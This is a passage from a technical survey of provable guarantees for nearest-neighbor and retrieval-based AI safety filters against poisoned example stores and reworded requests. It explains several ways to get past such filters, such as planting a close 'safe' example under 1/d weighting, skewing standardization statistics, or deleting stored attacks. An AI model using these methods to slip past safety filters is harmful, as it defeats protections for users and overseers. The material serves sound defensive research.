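Suppose the attacker makes one change. A new example close to the request enters the *k* nearest and pushes out the farthest of them. If the attacker deletes a neighbor, the next example in line takes its place. If the attacker alters a neighbor, it either votes differently or moves away and makes room for another. In every case, at most one of the *k* votes is different. At worst, the winning label loses that vote and the runner-up gains it, so the lead shrinks by two. If the winner starts with *s*ₐ votes and the runner-up with *s*_b, then after *e* changes:

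lead ≥ *s*ₐ − *s*_b − 2*e*

The verdict stands while the lead is above zero, or at zero if ties favor the winner. It therefore survives any number of changes up to:

*e* = ⌈(*s*ₐ − *s*_b + *t*) ÷ 2⌉ − 1

The brackets mean rounding up, and *t* is 1 if ties favor the winner and 0 otherwise.

When *k* is odd and there are only two labels, ties cannot happen, and the verdict survives one change for every vote above the bare majority. With *k* = 13 and a vote of 11 to 2, the verdict survives four changes, which leave the vote at 7 to 6 in the worst case, but a fifth can flip it. A unanimous vote survives six. The request in the worked example had a vote of 3 to 2, a bare majority, so its certificate is zero.

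An attacker who can relabel examples can always reach the limit. For example, relabeling five of the eleven unsafe neighbors turns an 11 to 2 vote for unsafe into a 7 to 6 vote for safe. The formula can't be improved for two labels unless the operator can rule out some kinds of change.

The proof also requires a fixed rule for breaking ties between stored examples at the same distance. If the filter broke ties at random, its neighbors could differ between runs even without an attack. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking examples by a cryptographic hash of their content, so that an attacker cannot alter the order of the genuine ones.

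The certificate also applies when an operator does not know whether today's store is clean, because Jia and colleagues count the same number of changes from the clean store to today's as from today's to the clean one. If today's store gives a vote of 11 to 2 and differs from the clean store by at most four changes, the clean store would have given the same verdict. Jia and colleagues do not discuss this use.

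Jia and colleagues summarize a whole test with certified accuracy, a proved lower bound on accuracy under any tampering of a given size. The simplest way to calculate it is to find the share of test requests that the filter classifies correctly and whose certificates cover that many changes. Suppose a filter with *k* = 13 classifies 95 of 100 requests correctly, 60 of them by 13 votes to 0, 25 by 11 to 2 and 10 by 8 to 5. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%. Its certified accuracy is still 95% for one change, but falls to 85% for two to four changes, 60% for five or six, and zero for seven.

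These limits are absolute numbers of examples, so enlarging the store doesn't raise them unless *k* rises too. Four changes are 4% of kNNGuard's 100 prompts but less than 0.01% of the 50,000 refusals in Safety Context Retrieval. The certificate is therefore useful against an attacker who can make only a few edits before someone notices, but of little use against a dishonest supplier of thousands of examples.

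### The first experiments

Jia and colleagues tested their certificate on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Both have ten classes with thousands of examples each, so they could set *k* to 5,000. With that *k*, a unanimous vote survives about 2,500 changes to the store.

The rival methods, bagging and deep partition aggregation (DPA), trained many classifiers and took a vote among them. Bagging trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random sample of the data. DPA split the data into separate parts, 2,500 for MNIST, and trained one classifier on each. Jia and colleagues adjusted the methods to have similar accuracy without an attack. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, the fixed-radius rule's certified accuracy was 22.9% higher than bagging's and 40.8% higher than DPA's.

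Nearest-neighbor rules did better partly because each poisoned example changes only one vote. In DPA, an altered example can leave one part and enter another, which corrupts two classifiers. In bagging, it can corrupt every classifier whose sample includes it.

Better representations also raised certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the researchers first used simple features based on the edges in each picture, because an attacker might have poisoned a pre-trained encoder. Switching to CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, raised the certified accuracy of the *k*-nearest-neighbor rule by 43.0% with 500 poisoned examples. An encoder that separates the classes well produces more lopsided votes, which have larger certificates.

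For a nearest-neighbor filter, the certificate requires only a subtraction after each vote. A similar guarantee about a neural judge's training data generally requires training many models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this many-model approach from classification to generated text. Its method splits the training data into shards and combines the resulting models. This also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The paper distinguishes proving that an output cannot change at all from proving that it cannot change to a particular harmful result. An operator of a safety filter may likewise care more that blocked attacks stay blocked than that every verdict stays the same.

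### Certifying several requests together

An attacker who can change enough stored examples to flip either of two verdicts may not be able to flip both. Jia and colleagues use this to prove a better bound for the fixed-radius rule, a method they call joint certification. With 1,000 poisoned examples on MNIST, it raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

Suppose a filter blocks one request by 11 votes to 2 and allows another by 11 to 2, and an attacker can make five changes, enough to flip either verdict alone. To bound the damage to both, the proof assumes in the attacker's favor that all five changes add a vote against each verdict. Each verdict still leads by four votes, so the attacker must also delete at least four unsafe examples to flip the block and at least four safe ones to flip the other verdict. Five changes cannot delete eight examples, so at least one verdict stands, and certified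 accuracy for the pair rises from zero to one half.

This works only if the requests in a group have different predicted labels. Otherwise, deleting one example could weaken several verdicts at once. It also fails for the *k*-nearest-neighbor rule, where adding one example can displace a neighbor that voted for the verdict, and can do so for many requests at once.

A group can contain at most one request per label, so ten labels allow a group of ten. A safety filter has only two labels, so a group can contain at most one blocked and one allowed request, and the proof does not show which of them is secure. Because two blocked harmful requests can never share a group, joint certification does not increase the number of attacks that an operator can guarantee to block.

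The distance between requests can limit how many verdicts an attacker flips, which labels cannot do, although this is not part of Jia and colleagues' method. Under a fixed radius *r* with Euclidean distance, no example can lie within *r* of two requests that are more than 2*r* apart. If many blocked requests are all that far apart and each has a lead of nine votes, twenty changes can reduce the leads by at most 40 votes in total. Flipping one verdict takes at least nine, so the attacker can flip no more than four. This bound applies to harmful requests on scattered subjects but not to forty rewordings of one attack.

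### Where today's filters break the proof

Jia and colleagues studied plain votes with fixed representations. The following calculations extend their argument to filters that they did not analyze.

Weighting votes by 1/*d* removes the limit. Suppose all 13 neighbors of a request are unsafe and lie at distance 0.5, so each has a weight of 2. A plain vote would still come out unsafe after six changes. But if an attacker plants one safe example at distance 0.01, it replaces one unsafe neighbor and has a weight of 100, while the remaining twelve have a combined weight of 24. The risk score falls from 1 to 0.19, and the request gets through. kNNGuard has this weakness because the weight formula Ronchetti gives has no upper limit.

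Capping the weights restores a certificate. If the filter treats every distance below 0.25 as 0.25, no example can weigh more than 4. Each change then removes at most 2 from the unsafe side of this vote and adds at most 4 to the safe side. After *e* changes, the totals are at worst 26 − 2*e* and 4*e*, so the verdict cannot flip with four or fewer changes. Giving closer examples more weight therefore lowers the number of tolerated changes by two compared with a plain vote.

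Standardizing the representations causes a different problem, because kNNGuard's means and standard deviations come from the 100 stored prompts. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and an attacker replaces a typical prompt with one that has an activation of 1,040. The mean becomes 50 and the standard deviation about 100. A difference of 10 between two prompts now counts as 0.1 instead of 1, so the coordinate has little effect on comparisons. If an attacker could do this to the coordinates that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, the neighbors of every request could change, even if the planted prompt was never among them. A real prompt may be unable to produce such an extreme activation, but the proof would have to show that it can't.

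An operator can fix this by calculating the means, standard deviations and layer weights from a vetted set of prompts and freezing them. If kNNGuard also used plain votes, one changed prompt could alter only one of the 13 votes at each of the nine layers. Because the layer weights add up to 1, the combined activation score could move by at most 1/13. A score of 11/13 would stay above 0.5 after four changes, as it would in a single vote. The same limit would apply to the embedding vote. kNNGuard's final score always lies between the activation and embedding scores, so if both stay above 0.5 after four changes, the final score does too.

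Automatic cleaning can let an attacker who is only able to add examples delete existing ones. In the store of questions about household chemicals, adding one unsafe example at 0.48 led Wilson's rule to delete both the new example and the correctly labeled safe example at 0.40. An added example that is a neighbor of many others could trigger several deletions, and a certificate that counted it as one change would then be wrong. The operator should include the cleaning step when calculating certificates, or leave deletions to a person.

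The search for neighbors must also be exact. Large stores often use approximate search, which speeds up retrieval by following links between stored examples. Adding an example can change those links, and the search may then miss a neighbor it used to find.

No certificate for the store covers the encoder. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody has poisoned CLIP, and a tampered encoder could move any request next to any examples the attacker chose. A legitimate update to the encoder also changes every distance, so the operator has to re-encode the whole store and recalculate the certificates. In LADE, the protected model is the encoder, so every update to that model has this effect. The certificates also do not cover changes to the request itself, which need a different kind of proof.

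### What the attacker can change

The general limit allows for every kind of tampering. An operator who can rule out some kinds, for example because contributors can add examples but not delete them, can often prove a stronger guarantee. The table applies the same reasoning to a vote of 11 unsafe to 2 safe, with ties going to "safe", and gives the number of changes the block is certain to survive.

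| What the attacker can do | 13 nearest neighbors | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel examples | 4 | 4 |
| Only add examples | 4 to 6 | 8 |
| Only delete examples | 4 or more | 8 |

Under a fixed radius, adding a safe example reduces the lead by one vote instead of two, because it doesn't push another example out. Deleting an unsafe example also reduces the lead by one. Eight additions leave the vote at 11 to 10, and a ninth produces a tie.

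Under the *k*-nearest-neighbor rule, additions push out the farthest neighbors first, so the result depends on which neighbors those are. If the two safe neighbors are the farthest, the attacker's first two additions only replace them, and the block survives six additions. If both are among the eight nearest, each of the first five additions removes an unsafe vote, and the fifth flips the verdict. The operator can work this out from a log that records the order of the neighbors. For deletions, the log must also include the examples that would move up to replace the deleted ones.

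A store of harmful examples with a frozen threshold has the strongest protection against additions. In LADE, adding an example can lower a request's mean distance to its five nearest stored requests but can't raise it, so a blocked request stays blocked after any number of additions. LADE loses this guarantee if the operator recalculates the threshold from the enlarged store.

Deleting an example from the store, unlike adding one, can let a blocked request through. Suppose the filter blocks a request when its mean distance to the five nearest examples is below 0.06. A request with distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09 has a mean of 0.05, so the filter blocks it. If the sixth-nearest example is at 0.10 and an attacker deletes the nearest, the mean rises to 0.066 and the request gets through. The operator should therefore restrict permission to delete much more tightly than permission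 to add.

If a filter blocks every request within a fixed radius of any stored attack, adding entries to the store can't unblock a request. An attacker would have to delete every stored attack within that radius of the request. If three rewordings of the same attack are stored within the radius, the request stays blocked after two of them are deleted. Removing near-copies from the store also removes this protection against deletion.

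Rewordings protect less if they all come from one source, because one dishonest supplier could withdraw or alter them all. To limit this, an operator can take the 13 sources nearest the request and count one vote from each, that of its nearest example. Replacing everything from one source then changes at most one vote. An 11-to-2 verdict therefore holds even if four suppliers are dishonest, however many examples each contributed. This requires at least 13 independent sources, which many operators will not have.

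If the attacker's access is limited, a failed certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) presents a method for settling such cases. It first narrows the possibilities with a fast approximate analysis, then searches what remains for a set of changes that flips the verdict. It reached a definite answer for most inputs in the paper's test collections. If the search finds an attack, the operator knows which examples to protect or supplement.

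### Many votes and rare harms

A vote can survive *e* changes only if *k* is at least 2*e* + 1, because even a unanimous vote survives only fewer than *k*/2 changes. But if *k* is larger than the group of related examples, the vote also counts unrelated ones. Jia and colleagues found that a smaller *k* gave higher accuracy without an attack but made certified accuracy fall faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

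The conflict is clearest for rare harms. Suppose a store has only five examples of a rare kind of attack, and every other example nearby is safe. The table shows how a plain vote classifies a new attack of that kind.

| *k* | Vote, unsafe to safe | Changes the block survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 to 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 5 to 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 to 6 | Not blocked |

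Setting *k* equal to the number of examples works best, and the filter then still catches the attack after two changes to the store. With *k* = 13, as in kNNGuard, it would miss the attack even without tampering. To withstand 1,000 changes, the filter would need at least 2,001 examples of the same harm, which are available for handwritten digits but not for a newly discovered jailbreak.

The operator can instead set the blocking threshold below half the votes. If two unsafe votes out of 13 are enough, the five examples protect against three changes. But an attacker can then block a harmless request that had no unsafe neighbors by planting only two unsafe examples. In general, if *m* unsafe votes are enough to block, a unanimous block survives *k* − *m* changes and a unanimous approval survives *m* − 1. These always add up to *k* − 1, so each reduction in *m* lets a unanimous block survive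 one more change and a unanimous approval one fewer.

A large certificate also makes the filter harder to correct, which limits the quick repairs that make example stores attractive. If no four changes to the store can flip a verdict, then four corrections can't flip it either. When an 11-to-2 vote wrongly blocks a harmless request, adding that request to the store once won't change the verdict. The operator would need at least five changes, or a separate rule that lets an exact match with a vetted example decide.

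### A certificate for small stores

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) presents a rule for classes with only a few examples each. A plain vote counts each neighbor equally regardless of distance, although a good encoder usually places a request much closer to its own class than to others. FCert uses those distances but limits how much any one of them can affect the result.

For each class, FCert sorts the distances from the request to the class's *K* stored examples, discards the *K*′ smallest and *K*′ largest, and averages the rest. It then picks the class with the smallest average. If an attacker changes *T* examples in a class, with *T* no larger than *K*′, they can raise the average most by moving the *T* nearest examples to the far end of the list, which shifts the averaged part up by *T* places. They can lower it most by doing the reverse.

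Suppose the distances to five unsafe examples are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to five safe examples are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With *K*′ = 2, FCert keeps only the middle distance of each class, and the verdict is "unsafe" because 3 is less than 7. If an attacker changes one example in each class, the middle distances become at worst 4 and 6, and the verdict stands. If the attacker changes two in each, both can become 5, which is a tie. FCert therefore certifies the verdict against one change per class. If the limit applies to the store as a whole, it certifies the verdict against two changes, because two cannot flip it however they are divided between the classes.

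Wang and colleagues proved that their certificate is tight, meaning that an attack with one more change than it allows can flip the verdict or force a tie. They tested FCert on pictures with 5, 10 or 15 examples per class, using the encoders CLIP and DINOv2. Without an attack, it was about as accurate as ordinary methods, and its certified accuracy was higher than that of the plain vote, bagging and DPA. They got the same ranking on text, sorting newsgroup posts by topic with embeddings from Google and OpenAI. The tests were small, with 100 inputs in the five-class setting.

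FCert would need some adaptation for a safety filter. Its proof assumes that every class keeps the same number of examples, so it covers an attacker who alters examples but not one who adds them. It also compares a request with every example in a class. If a store had ten kinds of harm with five examples each, all in one class, a new attack would be near the five examples of its own kind but far from the other 45, and FCert would discard the near ones as outliers before averaging. The operator would have to make each kind of harm a separate class and block a request that was closer to any of them than to the "safe" class. Harmful and harmless questions on one topic are also harder to tell apart than newsgroup topics, so the distances would differ too little for FCert to certify much.

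### Certifying a judge that reads retrieved examples

A judge that is given retrieved texts doesn't decide by counting votes, and one planted text in its prompt can affect how it interprets all the others. *SMSR* (2026) cites an attack on an agent's memory that achieved a 62% success rate with a single poisoned entry among 23,000.

RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, gives a language model one retrieved passage at a time and combines the separate answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. When there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, the system takes a majority vote.

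An attacker who plants *k*′ passages pushes the lowest-ranked *k*′ genuine ones out of the top *k*. The certificate therefore counts votes only among the top *k* − *k*′ genuine passages, and the leading answer is safe if its lead exceeds *k*′. If two of the top ten passages are planted, eight genuine ones remain. A vote of 6 to 2 among those eight has a lead of 4, so two planted votes cannot overturn it.

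Xiang and colleagues tested this on 100 multiple-choice questions about the news, with ten passages per question. Using the model Mistral-7B, RobustRAG answered 81% correctly when there was no attack, and they could prove that 71% would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage. No answer can be certified when five of the ten passages can be malicious. The proof doesn't depend on the models, which are long out of date.

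For free-text answers, RobustRAG counts keywords or combines the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and the guarantees are much weaker. On short-answer questions about the news, the keyword version with Mistral-7B was right 71% of the time without an attack and certifiably right 38% of the time with one planted passage. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as giving the model all the passages at once.

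A safety judge gives one of two answers, so the stronger guarantee could apply to it. The system would run the judge on the same request ten times, each time with a different stored example, and count the verdicts. But the judge could no longer compare a harmful example with its harmless counterpart, and that comparison kept Membrane's false refusals low. Storing each pair as a single entry would preserve the comparison, although one planted entry could then contain two misleading examples.

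Such a certificate could also be large mainly because the judge makes little use of the store. A judge that mostly ignores reversed labels on unsafe inputs, as Class-RAG did, might block a request ten times out of ten, whatever examples it was given. The certificate would be correct, but it would not cover poisoned training data.

### Guarantees with more conditions

Later systems let the model read several retrieved texts together again, and their proofs depend on more assumptions. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that voting on keywords or word probabilities loses too much information. Their system also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and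 gives that set to the language model.

With a perfect contradiction checker, the system selects exactly the genuine documents as long as they are in the majority. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers less than about 3% of the time and miss a contradiction between a genuine and a malicious answer at most about 16% of the time. The 3% limit becomes stricter as the number of documents grows. The checker they use is about 91% accurate on an ordinary test of contradiction checking and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. These scores make it doubtful that the checker meets the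 conditions, although they do not measure the same errors.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a different guarantee. Its system forms every possible subset of a given size from the retrieved texts, looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the subsets, and averages the embeddings of the texts in the cluster's central subset. The guarantee requires that most subsets contain no poisoned text. With ten retrieved texts, it allows two poisoned texts if each subset has two texts, but only one if each has three, because two poisoned texts would leave fewer than half of the subsets clean (56 of 120).

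In a test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the system was 71% accurate and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. But the proof only limits how far the averaged embedding can move, and even a small movement could change a request's classification from "unsafe" to "safe". The limit that the system can calculate in practice is three times the cluster's angular radius. No two directions are more than 180 degrees apart, so the limit rules out nothing if the radius is 60 degrees or more.

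*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each retrieved document shifts the hidden activations of a separate encoder, then discards the documents whose shifts differ from the majority's. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned document if most documents are genuine, the genuine ones shift the activations in similar directions, and the poisoned ones differ from them by a large enough margin. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the encoder. An operator cannot check the margin in advance, because it depends on texts that the attacker writes.

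The RAGSentinel paper compares its system with RobustRAG, planting one poisoned document among ten. On one set of questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded 3% of the time against RAGSentinel, 6% against RobustRAG and 38% with no defense. On another set, with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG did better, with a 3% attack success rate and 87% accuracy, compared with 5% and 77% for RAGSentinel. RobustRAG took about three times as long per question, but it doesn't depend on the poisoned text looking different from the rest.

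*SMSR* protects the long-term memory of agents by retrieving more entries than it needs and drawing a random sample from them. If a system retrieved 50 entries and used ten, a single planted entry would reach the model only one time in five, even if it ranked first. In the paper's tests, attacks with one planted entry succeeded at similar rates against SMSR and the rival system A-MemGuard, but A-MemGuard has no formal guarantee. A safety filter that sampled this way might give different verdicts on the same request, so its log would have to include the sample. An attacker who could resend a blocked request would also get another draw each time.

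Methods that rely on agreement are also less suited to an example store than to a collection of documents. Documents that answer the same question should mostly agree, but the examples nearest a borderline request should often have different labels. Discarding the minority as suspicious could remove correctly labeled border examples, as Wilson's rule does.

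## How far an input must change to alter the answer

Most attackers cannot change the example store. They can only reword their requests, and the voting certificate of Jia and colleagues does not cover rewording. Rewording a request moves its representation, and if it moves far enough, other stored examples become the nearest and the verdict changes. An operator can use distances the filter already measures to calculate how far the representation can move without changing the verdict.

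### The margin around a request

Suppose a filter gives each request the label of its single nearest example. That example lies at distance *d*₁, and the nearest example with the other label lies at *d*₂. If the representation moves by *m*, its distance to the first example grows by at most *m*, and its distance to any example with the other label shrinks by at most *m*. The verdict therefore stands as long as:

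*d*₁ + *m* < *d*₂ − *m*, or *m* < (*d*₂ − *d*₁) ÷ 2

With distances of 0.2 and 0.5, the margin is 0.15. No shorter move can change the answer, whatever its direction.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the distance by way of a third. Euclidean distance satisfies it, but cosine distance doesn't. If a representation is turned by 45 degrees twice in the same direction, each turn covers a cosine distance of 0.29, but the distance from start to finish is 1. An operator whose filter uses cosine distance can scale the representations to length 1 and convert, because the Euclidean distance is then the square root of twice the cosine distance. Cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.5 become Euclidean distances of 0.63 and 1.00, which give a margin of 0.18.

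### The exact distance to the boundary

The margin allows for the worst case, in which the request moves directly away from one example and directly toward the other. This is possible only if the request lies on the straight line between them. Otherwise, the boundary is farther away than the margin.

With Euclidean distance, the points equally far from two examples form a flat boundary that crosses the line between them at its midpoint. Let *s* be the distance between the examples. Let *t* be how far along the line from the nearer example the request lies, and *h* its distance from the line. By Pythagoras' theorem:

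*d*₁² = *t*² + *h*² and *d*₂² = (*s* − *t*)² + *h*²

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *d*₂² − *d*₁² = *s*² − 2*st*. The request has to travel *s*/2 − *t* to reach the boundary, so:

distance to boundary = (*d*₂² − *d*₁²) ÷ (2*s*)

This distance is never smaller than the margin. The numerator equals (*d*₂ − *d*₁)(*d*₂ + *d*₁), and *s* is at most *d*₁ + *d*₂ by the triangle inequality, so the distance is at least (*d*₂ − *d*₁) ÷ 2. The table shows the distance for *d*₁ = 0.2 and *d*₂ = 0.5.

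| Distance between the two examples | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.7 (request between them) | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 (request beyond the nearer one) | 0.35 |

In a full store, the operator has to repeat the calculation for every example with the other label, because the nearest such example may not have the nearest boundary. If the request's nearest neighbor is 0.2 away, and an example with the other label is 0.5 from the request and 0.3 from that neighbor, its boundary is 0.35 from the request. Another example with the other label, 0.55 from the request on the side opposite the neighbor, has its boundary only 0.175 away.

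### Finding the shortest change

The smallest of these distances is safe but often too cautious, because after a change of that size the input may still be closest to another example with the original label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to compute the exact smallest change for a filter that uses a single neighbor. For each stored example with a different label, the method finds the shortest move that brings the input closer to that example than to any example with the original label. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. For common neural networks, the corresponding problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

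Each quadratic program has a "dual", a companion problem that bounds the same answer from below. Any move that satisfies the original problem is a working attack, so the shortest successful change is no longer than that move. A set of solutions to the duals gives a minimum length for that change. The two bounds are equal at the optimum, and an operator who stops early still has a range that contains the true length.

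The researchers tested this on the MNIST digits. Each test picture produced about 54,000 quadratic programs, but quick checks ruled out all but two or three. Over 100 pictures, the shortest change that altered the answer averaged 1.491, and a lower bound calculated from the boundary formula averaged 1.370. A simpler attack, which moved each picture straight toward a nearby example of another digit, needed an average change of 1.851. That is about a quarter larger than the shortest change, so testing a filter with this attack alone would overstate its robustness by about that much.

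Wang and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbor rule with a small neural network when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1. On pictures of digits, the attack raised the nearest-neighbor rule's error rate from 3.41% to 27.06% and the network's from 1.07% to 81.68%. On pictures of clothing, their error rates under attack were similar, at 78.25% for the nearest-neighbor rule and 81.85% for the network, but the nearest-neighbor rule had a much higher error rate without an attack. Wang and colleagues do not claim that the nearest-neighbor rule is the better model, and they expect it to do poorly on more complex pictures.

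### More than one neighbor

A margin can also be calculated for a plain vote among the *k* nearest examples. Let *a* be the distance from the input to the example that gives the winning label a majority of *k* (the third-nearest with that label when *k* = 5), and let *b* be the same distance for the other label. Moving the input by *m* changes each distance by at most *m*, so the margin is (*b* − *a*) ÷ 2.

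In the worked example, the unsafe examples lie at 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and the safe ones at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.32. If these were Euclidean distances, the margin would be 0.05 with *k* = 1 or *k* = 3 but only 0.01 with *k* = 5. Counting more neighbors can therefore make a verdict easier to change.

LADE's rule also has a margin. Moving a request by a distance *m* changes its mean distance to the five nearest harmful requests by at most *m*. With a threshold of 0.06, a request whose mean distance is 0.05 therefore stays blocked if it moves less than 0.01. Votes weighted by 1/*d* need a separate calculation, because moving a request very close to one safe example gives that example most of the weight.

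Finding the exact shortest change takes much more computation as *k* grows. Each possible group of *k* stored examples has a Voronoi cell, the region of points whose *k* nearest neighbors are exactly those examples. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) describes each cell by up to *k*(*n* − *k*) flat boundaries, where *n* is the number of stored examples. For kNNGuard's 100 prompts, there are 100 possible cells when *k* = 1, 161,700 when *k* = 3, and about 7 quadrillion when *k* = 13, each with up to 1,131 boundaries. Many of these cells are empty, but a program that checks every group must test those too.

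*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) avoids examining every Voronoi cell by searching outward from the input. If the search covers everything within a given distance and finds no cell with a different verdict, this proves that no change within that distance can alter the verdict.

The alternative is to accept a range. Wang and colleagues found a lower bound that takes no longer to compute for large *k* than for small *k*. They tested it on distinguishing the digit 0 from the digit 8.

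| *k* | Proved lower bound | Shortest successful attack found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 3.64 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 |

The true average lies between the two columns. They differ by 10% at *k* = 1 and by 73% at *k* = 9, so the easily computed bound becomes less informative about the vote's robustness as *k* grows.

### How many neighbors a growing store needs

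A larger store does not necessarily make the filter harder to fool. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that if *k* stays fixed while the store grows without limit, the smallest change that flips a verdict shrinks to zero wherever both labels can occur.

Suppose 99% of the requests in some region are harmful and 1% are harmless, and the filter checks the three nearest stored examples (*k* = 3). The chance that all three examples nearest a given point are harmless is one in a million. If the stored examples are dense enough, such clusters occur by chance close to every request, and an attacker only has to find one. The filter can still be accurate on ordinary requests, because few of them land in a cluster.

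The problem disappears if *k* grows fast enough, at a rate proportional to:

√(*d* × *n* × log *n*)

Here *d* is the number of coordinates in a representation. The vote then becomes as robust as the best possible classifier, which may itself be fragile. For 50,000 examples with 384 coordinates each, the formula gives about 14,000 neighbors, before multiplying by a constant. For 100 examples it gives about 420, more than the store contains. The researchers consider such values too high for practical use and leave open whether the number of neighbors could grow more slowly and still be enough.

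### Separating the labels in the store

Deleting examples that lie too close to examples with the other label also makes verdicts harder to flip. Yang and colleagues call this adversarial pruning. It removes the fewest examples needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2*r* apart, for a chosen *r*. If a request then lies at distance *d* from its nearest remaining example, every example with the other label is at least 2*r* − *d* away, so the margin is at least *r* − *d*. There is no guarantee for a request more than *r* from every remaining example.

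With two labels, a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of stored examples to delete. Yang and colleagues show that pruning approximates the classifier that keeps the largest possible share of inputs correctly labeled under every change shorter than *r*. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that pruning approaches this classifier as the store grows.

In tests on nine small datasets, pruning made the smallest change that fooled a single-neighbor classifier 1.19 to 4.69 times as large on average. Adding altered copies of the stored examples with correct labels made the classifier easier to fool on eight of the nine datasets. An operator who repairs a filter by adding the attacks it missed should therefore check the margins of nearby requests as well as their verdicts. The averages include only inputs that each classifier got right without an attack, so they do not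 show how much pruning reduces accuracy.

That drawback could be serious in a safety filter. In the store of questions about household chemicals, the closest examples with different labels are the safe one at 0.40 and the unsafe one at 0.60. With *r* = 0.15, pruning has to delete one of them. For a single-neighbor filter, deleting the safe example moves the boundary from 0.50 to 0.40, which blocks more harmless questions, while deleting the unsafe one moves it to 0.60, which lets more attacks through. The method treats the two deletions as equally good. It also works against the practice of storing each harmful request with a similar harmless one, since these pairs are meant to be close together.

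### Users change text, not representations

In the MNIST tests, the classifier compared pixels directly, so a guarantee about distance applied directly to changes in the image. A text filter instead compares encoder outputs. One typo might move a request's representation by 0.01 or by 0.4, so a margin of 0.15 does not show how many typos it would take to change the verdict.

The guarantee extends to text only if each edit moves the representation by at most a known amount *L*, called a Lipschitz constant. If *L* is 0.04, three edits move the representation by at most 0.12, so a verdict with a margin of 0.15 cannot change. Four edits could move it by 0.16, which exceeds the margin, so the verdict is no longer guaranteed.

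Mathematicians usually define Lipschitz constants for inputs that are lists of numbers. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can measure changes to text by the Levenshtein distance instead. This is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another.

Finding a useful constant for a deep network is hard. The standard method multiplies the constants of all the layers. If twelve layers could each stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 130, even if no real edit came close to that effect. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, keep the product small by dividing each layer's output by its constant during training. One pass through the classifier is then enough to prove that a verdict will stay the same under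 a certain number of edits. On a collection of news articles, they proved that 38.80% of the classifier's answers were correct and would stay correct after any single edit, and 13.93% after any two edits. The method covers convolutional networks, which are simpler than the language models that filters use as encoders.

### Smoothed encoders

Smoothing limits how far an encoder's output can move, without requiring an analysis of its layers. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, encodes each copy and averages the results. A small change to the input barely changes the noisy copies as a group, so the average cannot move far. If every representation has length 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, the average moves by at most 0.80/*σ* for each unit of change in the input. With *σ* = 2 and a margin of 0.15, no input change shorter than about 0.37 can alter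 the answer.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova et al., 2022) uses this idea, averaging embeddings over noisy copies of an input, to certify classifiers that compare the input with one average representation per class. The paper works with images, where noise can change each pixel slightly. Characters and words can't be changed by small amounts, so smoothing methods for text delete or replace them at random. The system estimates the average embedding from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee is very likely to hold but not certain, and each copy requires another run of the encoder. More noise gives a better bound, but it can also make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, which shrinks the margin.

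### Checking a finite set of edits

An operator can instead list the edits to guard against, run the filter on every edited version of a request and check whether any verdict changes. This needs no Lipschitz constant and works with any encoder and voting rule, but the number of versions grows quickly with the number of edits. With a 95-character alphabet, a 100-character request has about 19,000 versions that differ by one edit. Checking them all would take about 15 minutes at kNNGuard's speed of 47 milliseconds per prompt. Two edits give about 180 million versions, which would take more than three months to check.

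Interval methods are faster because they check many versions of a text at once. They calculate the lowest and highest values each coordinate could take, then follow these ranges through the network. But Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that the methods need texts of a fixed length, so they can't handle insertions or deletions. If any character can change at any position, the ranges also become so wide that they include every text of that length, and the check proves nothing. Researchers have therefore mostly used interval methods for word substitutions from short lists of synonyms.

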